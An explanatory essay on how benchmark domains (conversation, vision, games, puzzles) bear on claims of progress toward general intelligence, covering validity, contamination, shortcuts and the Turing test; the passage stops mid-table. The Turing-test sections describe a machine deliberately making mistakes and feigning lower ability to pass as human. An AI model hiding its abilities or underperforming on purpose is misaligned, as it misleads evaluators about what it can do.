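# Choosing benchmark domains for measuring progress toward general intelligence

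## What is a test of general intelligence supposed to show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The practice began in the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same programs on rival machines to decide which one to buy. In the 1980s IBM and the American defence research agency DARPA brought a similar method to speech recognition and machine translation, where every team worked from the same data and a referee scored the results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts this history and stresses that the early tasks had a practical purpose. For example, sponsors wanted programs that could transcribe recorded speech with few errors.

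Researchers and companies now cite high benchmark scores as evidence of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with general intelligence. People usually judge general intelligence against human ability. A narrow system, by contrast, does well in one domain (one kind of activity, such as chess or translation) and cannot carry that ability to others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

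A benchmark for general intelligence could take its tasks from almost any domain. The meaning of a high score depends on which domain is chosen and on how general intelligence is defined, and there is no agreed definition.

### Three definitions

The most formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, here, is anything that acts and receives rewards. They then turned the idea into a formula:

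Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it collects a high reward in one rather complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward so far would score higher.

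No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Legg and Hutter's definition cannot itself serve as a test. They suggest testing an agent on a large sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described the task as far from straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects that principle as a basis for the definition. Some weighting is unavoidable because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments, and a different weighting could rank the same agents differently. Legg and Hutter also admit that they do not know how well a human would score.

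Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built in and how much experience it has had. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it by building in more knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to any new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it would master the game, but it would be no better prepared for anything else. Chollet's real example is Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

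Few people deny that quick learning is part of intelligence, but the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that a benchmark that defines intelligence as quick learning may end up measuring skill at one class of abstract puzzle.

Companies mostly define AGI by comparison with people. Fletcher and Khan (2026) collect the main definitions in *Pathways to AGI*. OpenAI's charter refers to autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the comparison is with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. The choice of tasks is not neutral either. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li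 and Smart (2024) observe in *Unsocial Intelligence* that defining AGI by economic value treats other work as less important, and that leaving out physical tasks ranks them below mental ones.

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team under Meredith Ringel Morris tried to make the comparison more practical. The team proposed six levels of performance, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", graded narrow and general systems separately, and rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI. But Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reported that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to measure human performance. The proposal therefore gives little help in choosing a benchmark. The same article quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists. She argues that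 different problems need different abilities and that some abilities conflict with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly.

All three definitions center on the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, but they differ on how much a given result shows. Suppose a system passes the bar exam. On the human-matching view, it has done one more cognitive task as well as a person. Chollet would want to know how much law, and how many old exam papers, the system had seen beforehand. For Legg and Hutter, the exam is one environment among infinitely many.

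### From a score to a conclusion

A bar exam score matters because people want to know whether the system can do legal work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the similar example of someone who lets a program file their taxes and wants to know whether it can do mathematics. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea its modern form in 1955, for traits such as personality that no one can observe directly.

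Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what its scores are taken to show. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, to be a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They are more guarded about reading its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models (AI systems that work with text) from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 32.4% compared the systems with a human baseline, the score of a defined group of people on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it describes academic practice in that period. Its reviewers also agreed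 only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. Even so, only a large error in these figures would change the conclusion that benchmarking practice was weak.

A benchmark can also be valid when it is released but stop being useful later. One cause is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. If the ten strongest systems all score between 98% and 100% on a school arithmetic quiz, the quiz cannot rank them or measure further progress.

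Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. GSM8K is again a likely case, because scores fell significantly when researchers gave models fresh questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version, in which research teams keep methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest. Over years, the methods come to fit the test even if no question leaks.

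A shortcut is a way of scoring well without the ability the test was meant to require, as when an image classifier relies on surface texture instead of recognising the object. Tests designed for people are especially vulnerable to shortcuts. An IQ test is based on the assumption that the person taking it is not a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions, but Legg and Hutter note that a machine could be just that. Such a machine might score respectably and be nearly useless at anything else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that a machine that matches a human's score on the bar exam or the SAT may not be able to do what that human can.

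One defence against contamination is to control what the system could have seen. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) suggests training a system only on material from before the publication of the paper that introduced Bitcoin, then giving it the earlier research that paper drew on to see whether it can produce something equivalent. This is a retrospective test, because the people who set it already know the correct answer. In a prospective test, such as asking a system to prove an open mathematical conjecture, nobody knows the answer when the test begins, so it can't have leaked. However, the examiners have no known answer to check the system's work against, and a failure is hard to interpret because the problem may be too hard for anyone to solve.

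### Ruling in and ruling out

Chess was once a favourite test of machine intelligence, but Deep Blue won by brute search, and researchers learned little from its win about anything except chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell had listed what chess demands of human players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers reasonably hoped that a machine would need these abilities too in order to play at the top level.

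Chollet argues that playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, while a machine may have learned or been programmed to play some other way. He therefore thinks critics have a point when they say that a computer that does something clever isn't thinking. The writer Pamela McCorduck had complained that critics said this every time.

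This quarrel comes from two different uses of a test. A test can rule general intelligence in if only a general system would pass it. It can rule general intelligence out if any general system would pass it, because a system that fails is then not general. The eyesight check for a driving licence can only rule driving ability out, since almost every good driver passes it but so do many people who cannot drive. Winning a rally rules driving ability in, although most good drivers would lose.

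Suppose that a system is either general or not, which is a simplification, and that a given system has a 10% chance of being general before any testing. Nearly all general systems pass Test A, but so do half of the narrow ones. Test B is hard enough that most general systems fail it, but narrow systems hardly ever pass.

| Invented example | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance the system is general after a pass | Chance after a failure |
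|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 95% | 50% | about 17% | about 1% |
| Test B | 40% | 1% | about 82% | about 6% |

The figures can be checked with a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, of which 100 are general and 900 narrow. On Test A, 95 general systems and 450 narrow ones pass, so about 17% of the 545 that pass are general. Of the 455 that fail, only 5 are general, or about 1%. On Test B, 40 general systems and 9 narrow ones pass, so about 82% of the 49 that pass are general. Of the 951 that fail, 60 are general, so failing lowers the chance that a system is general only from 10% to about 6%.

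Arguments about AGI often go wrong when a sceptic cites a failure on Test B or an enthusiast cites a pass on Test A, because either result shows very little.

Test B is strong evidence only because 1% of narrow systems pass it (third column), and that is the number people are most likely to get wrong. People who chose chess as a test, for example, in effect assumed that narrow systems could not play it well. Contamination and shortcuts also raise the share of narrow systems that pass. If leaked answers let 20% of them pass Test B, 180 narrow systems pass alongside the 40 general ones, and a pass raises the chance that a system is general to only about 18%, hardly better than Test A. Scores would rise even though the test itself had not changed.

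### Can a finite set of tasks stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to measure general ability with benchmarks. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book, from which their paper takes its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but after walking through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, the monster Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper addresses claims about general vision or general language understanding rather than AGI, but it treats those claims as logically prior, because a finite set of tasks that cannot establish general vision can hardly establish general intelligence.

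Part of their case concerns how people build benchmarks. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that its makers described as the most comprehensive coverage of the image world. They took its categories from an English dictionary database, and in the 2011 version 45% of the images came from the United States, against 1% from China and 1.2% from India. GLUE is a set of language tasks whose designers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them partly by licensing, file format and whether the task left room for improvement. None of these choices follows from a theory of what seeing or understanding involves. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

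The other part is a matter of principle. Any dataset is finite and comes from a particular time, place and point of view, so adding tasks would not make a benchmark general. Raji and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for well-defined tasks, but they want researchers to stop calling them general.

The evidence for the first part is strong. The second is open to the reply that a test can be informative without covering everything. Polling firms, for example, question a thousand voters rather than the entire electorate. Bean and colleagues similarly treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and recommend choosing them at random or by some other systematic method. Hawkins accepts that small tests give only a directional indication of progress toward AGI, a modest claim that the museum argument does not undermine.

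One weakness of this reply is that nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from, as a pollster has a list of voters. Legg and Hutter do define a population of tasks, but they weight the tasks in a way that many people have no reason to accept. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data is easy to get. They illustrate the danger with a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large ones.

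Several weak tests can still provide strong evidence together if their results are independent. Suppose a system passes five tests like Test A above. If a narrow system's result on one test had no bearing on its results on the others, and the same held for general systems, then passing all five would raise the probability that the system is general from 10% to about 73%. Real tests are seldom so independent. As Chollet points out, developers usually know all the tasks in advance and can prepare a system for each of them. If a single round of preparation is enough to pass all five tests, passing them is little more evidence of generality than passing one.

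So the museum argument shows that a score on a set of tasks is not itself general ability. A score can still be evidence for or against general ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on the tasks and on how well narrow systems do on them. Researchers have looked for suitable tasks in five areas: human-like conversation, seeing and acting in the physical world, scientific research, paid work, and tasks that most people find easy. Scientific research tasks can be questions with known answers or open problems, and the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett even defines AGI as an artificial scientist. The tasks that most people find easy include Chollet's ARC puzzles and tests based on lists of human cognitive abilities.

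## How much does human-like conversation show?

Conversation is the oldest of these proposals. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick out the person.

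Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any subject and because typing keeps appearance and physical ability out of the test. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In his sample dialogue, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. He also pointed out that examiners already use something like the game in oral exams, where follow-up questions can reveal whether a student understands an answer or has learnt it parrot fashion.

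In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. This fits his later remark that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So from the start, a good player had to hide some of its abilities.

Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often assume. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, but he did not set this as a pass mark. He also conceded that the odds might be weighted against the machine, which could think in a way quite unlike a person's, but replied that this need not worry anyone if a machine does pass. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

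### Failing the test

The psychologist Robert French illustrated this limitation with a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). Seagulls are the only flying animals on a Nordic island. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Snowballs and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets and bats, because the test detects only flight like that of a Nordic seagull. French thought that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence, although he agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent.

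French did not expect a computer to pass the Turing test, because a shrewd judge could ask what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people build up without noticing. Before the test, the judge asks a group of people to rate invented words, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expected people to find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, because "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge then gives the same questions to both players and picks as human whichever comes closer to the group's average. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French claimed flatly that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

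Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that text alone carries many of these associations. His program searched 350 million web pages and counted how often words occurred together. French answered in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even simple examples, and that a clever interrogator could expose a better one. Language models have since learned from far more text by much better methods, so Turney's general point looks stronger now. A judge using French's polls might still expose a current system, but that would only support French's parable, since a machine can fail such questions because its experience differs from a human's, whatever its intelligence.

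### Passing without intelligence

The philosopher Ned Block disagreed with French that passing would prove intelligence. In Block (1981), *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he leaves out the judge, who could be gullible or prejudiced, and considers a machine that would reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He imagines one that works from a list. A conversation of limited length can take only finitely many forms, so in principle a team could write down every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever someone typed a remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and type the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but in Block's view all the intelligence it showed would belong to the people who wrote the list.

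Nobody could ever build Block's machine, because it would have to store every sensible conversation of a given length. If each character left only two sensible choices on average, there would be about 10^301 possible conversations of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his reading of the example and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

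The machine matters less for choosing a benchmark than it does in philosophy, because a pass is weaker evidence only if people can build narrow systems that pass. Some simple programs already do surprisingly well. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. "My father is afraid of everybody" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The tendency to read a mind into such a program is now called the ELIZA effect.

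Programs competed to converse like humans at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the event, at which the computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so they confined each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The ten judges, members of the public hired through a newspaper advertisement, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. On average they ranked both people as more human than any program, but five of them took the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so it could talk nonsense and still appear to be on the subject. Three judges took one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay, for a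 computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Shieber objected that the restrictions removed the reason for using conversation as a test, which is that a judge can raise any topic. He compared the contest to an imaginary prize for human flight, set up in 1492. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and 25 years later everyone is still making springs. Such tricks continued after the contest lifted its limit on topics. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner used the persona of a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

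These contests discredit weak versions of the Turing test more than Turing's own. But his version depends on judges who are suspicious and know what to ask. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum later proposed using experts as judges.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test that needs no judges. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom were involved, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The system has to answer what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one.

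The pairs were a defence against tricks. A system sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A crude rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it does no better than guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus, where "fast" points to the racecar because the two words often appear together. The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense, such as knowing that a big object won't fit into a small container. People score about 95%.

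The best of six systems at the only formal contest, in 2016, scored 58% on a related set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun questions.

Researchers later found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences, despite Levesque's rule. When another group corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and leaks from the training text, the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence.

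The examples of blunders by language models date from 2022, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The models that solved the schemas were an early stage of the technology behind today's chatbots, so the result was progress. But it did not mean that machines had acquired common sense, because the schemas' designers had underestimated how well a system could do without it, as people had with chess.

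### A modern Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, went back to the game with a person, a machine and a judge. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

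Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each played under two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The persona version also told it to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, leaves out full stops, mostly replies in fewer than five words and does not know much about the world. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona because it did best in an earlier trial. They added ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the system for the person, so blind guessing would give 50%.

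| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed significantly more human than the actual humans in both groups. Judges in earlier three-way tests had identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Turing's forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years later than he predicted.

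The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success, although it didn't make the model more capable and told it to appear to know less. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. The judges mostly weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned writing style. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something an AI would know. Similar reasoning had led judges to mistake Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much, but it worked better here.

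Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than a real person in every game it wins. This argument is only partly convincing, because if judges go by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who happens to write stiffly. Jones and Bergen leave to later experiments whether expert judges, longer conversations or prizes for accuracy would change the outcome. Better judges would make the test harder to pass, but not necessarily a better test of intelligence if a machine's best strategy is still to pretend to be less capable than it is.

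### Is general intelligence already here?

The *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) soon used the 73% figure to support a much larger claim, that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, which Gopnik denies, and ask what evidence would persuade us that a person has it.

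Chen and colleagues rest their case on more than conversation. They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that the leading language models meet the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it.

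Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence and that Chen and colleagues mistake improving approximations of intelligence for the real thing. The first point is true, but the case Chen and colleagues make is cumulative and does not depend on any one benchmark. Evidence that narrow systems can pass the tests they cite would be a stronger objection. That is a serious worry for the Turing test, given how much the result depended on a persona. Their case therefore depends mostly on the expert tier.

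Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to the question itself and to Chen and colleagues' slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people use the second term for something more specific, such as the economic standard in OpenAI's charter. A machine could be intelligent in a fairly general way and still fall well short of that standard.

Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of holding "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". That is a fair criticism of anyone who picks a harder test merely because a machine has passed the last one, but not of Kocijan and colleagues, who re-examined their own test and found specific reasons why a high score had meant less than they expected.

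### Voting on chatbots

The conversational benchmark that AI companies have watched most closely is Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes feed a rating like those in chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

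where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes. Because visitors write the questions, the supply is always fresh, and a relative scale has no ceiling for the best models to hit. Those are real advantages over a fixed list of questions.

No people compete in the Arena, so its ratings don't show how models compare with humans. Voters also choose the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one, especially when the question is beyond them. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

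*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found problems in how the operators ran the Arena. A few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and Meta tried 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. A company can use that data to train its models to please the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues suspect that these problems built up through successive design choices and concessions to large providers, and they do not allege a plan to favour anyone. They sent the operators their recommendations before publishing.

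The operators answered that any company may submit models, and that a company that submits more of them is not being unfairly favored. This partly answers the complaint about fairness, but not the statistical one. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high by luck. Fresh votes would gradually correct this, but some of the error remains if the votes that picked the winner also count towards its published rating.

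## How much do seeing and acting in the world show?

Turing had his players type so that appearance and physical ability would not affect the result. Some researchers think this left out the hardest part of intelligence. A one-year-old can't hold a conversation, but she can recognise a toy from any side, crawl around a chair to reach it and pick it up.

Vision also has practical advantages as a test domain. A program can mark millions of answers to "What is in this photograph?" without human judges. Nearly all people and most animals can see, and pigeons have learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, so a lack of schooling wouldn't explain a failure.

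In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is much more recent and feels like work. People therefore tend to misjudge which tasks will be hard for a machine.

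Evolution took much longer to produce creatures that could sense their surroundings and move about in them than to add language and expert knowledge. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that AI researchers should divide their effort the same way, starting with complete robots that cope with real surroundings and then adding abilities in layers. In his robots, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and higher layers gave it somewhere to go. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, roamed the offices collecting empty soda cans.

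Both arguments suggest testing machines on the abilities that evolution took longest to produce. Neither shows that only a general system could see well, but many researchers believed this. They called computer vision "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without also solving general intelligence. As with chess, they assumed that hardly any narrow system would pass the test.

### The ImageNet contest

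The ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, tested that assumption. Its organisers gave every team about 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection for training, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The teams' programs then had to label about 100,000 photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, because a picture of a desk might also show a lamp, and it made an error only if none of the five matched the official label.

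The best error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings, cut it to about 15%, and most of the field soon adopted the method. By 2015 the best rate was below 4%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on the task, labelled 1,500 of the photographs himself and got about 5% wrong.

That didn't mean machines now saw better than people. The 1,000 categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, and a second person who tried a smaller sample got about 12% wrong. The human error rate depended heavily on how well the person had learned the categories.

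Researchers had tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, so the classifiers might have come to fit those particular photographs too closely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues checked this by collecting a new test set with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less than the weaker ones. If years of reuse had made the test unreliable, the later models should have lost more. ImageNet was therefore still a good way to rank classifiers, although its scores overstated how accurate they would be on new photographs of the same kind.

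A new test set collected the same way as the training set can't expose a shortcut that works in both. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a program can find cows by looking for grass, and it will do well on new photographs collected the same way. A photograph of a cow on a beach would expose the problem. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that rely on an image's background or texture, and notes that this is hard to prevent when all the training images share the same bias.

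Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat many failures of neural networks as symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They note that psychologists who study animals have met it too. The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching its questioner, who relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number.

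All this evidence concerns classifiers of the 2010s, which learned to do one job from labelled photographs. It shows that good object recognition does not require general intelligence, since those classifiers could do nothing else, but we can learn little from it about what current systems can see.

### Human-level play at a video game

Games seemed a better test because a player has to act on what it sees. In 2015 DeepMind reported that its program DQN had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score, and reached human level at many of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, DQN scored more than ten times as much as a professional games tester.

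Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thought the label "human-level" was meaningless. In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), he wrote that merely changing the screen's brightness made the Breakout program play dramatically worse, although it doesn't affect people at all. He gives no figures, and his company was working on a rival approach, so it is hard to know how large the effect was. The company's *Schema Networks* (2017) reports that a different program, A3C, learned the standard version of Breakout but struggled when the experimenters moved the paddle or put a wall in the middle. That paper also compared a competitor's method with the company's own.

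George proposed calling a result human-level only if the system learns from few examples, copes with data unlike its training data, and can handle new questions or tasks. The first condition is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The ImageNet contest tested none of the three abilities, because it supplied over a million training examples, drew its test photographs from the same collection, and used the same task for every photograph.

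### Pictures that people find easy

Current systems take text and images together, and anyone can ask them any question about a picture, so researchers have begun testing them with questions that need no expertise. Chollet's ARC puzzles also use pictures, but they mainly test whether a system can discover a rule.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of children's vision. They include mazes, finding a matching shape and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children, and the model trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points. The children all came from one school, so the comparison by age is rough. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap, with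 children of six and seven averaging 95.3 and GPT-5 averaging 67.3.

These scores rose quickly. On LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page, a third-party leaderboard that covers only four models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 leads with 68.5%.

A harder test appeared in July 2026 in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). People keep moving their eyes as they look, and their gaze takes different paths over the same painting depending on what they want to find out. A language model instead converts a picture once into a fixed set of codes and then reasons in words. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed pictures that no short description can capture. In one, the participant has to follow a single rope through a tangle from end to end and read off the labels it passes. A program laid out the exact geometry, so the right answer was certain, and an image generator then made the result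 look like a photograph.

Three people scored 96.1% on the 85 questions. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. It scored 2.4% when the researchers left out the picture, and also 2.4% when it had the picture but answered without any reasoning. More reasoning raised the cost per question nearly a hundredfold and the score by only eight points. The models usually went wrong within the first two steps when tracing a path, and they tended to report no differences when asked to spot them between two pictures.

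Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% by looking alone and 50.6% when it could write and run its own image-processing code. Using code took about 14 minutes and $7.63 per question, while people needed about half a minute. Some errors remained because the model couldn't detect its code's mistakes. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the result. A score on such a benchmark therefore measures the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

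GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has no score on that test. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested it on 55 existing benchmarks covering 34 visual abilities and compared it with people and specialist programs where possible. The table gives some of the results in each task's scoring units.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Best specialist program |
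|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| Spatial reasoning about flat images | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 98.9 | – |
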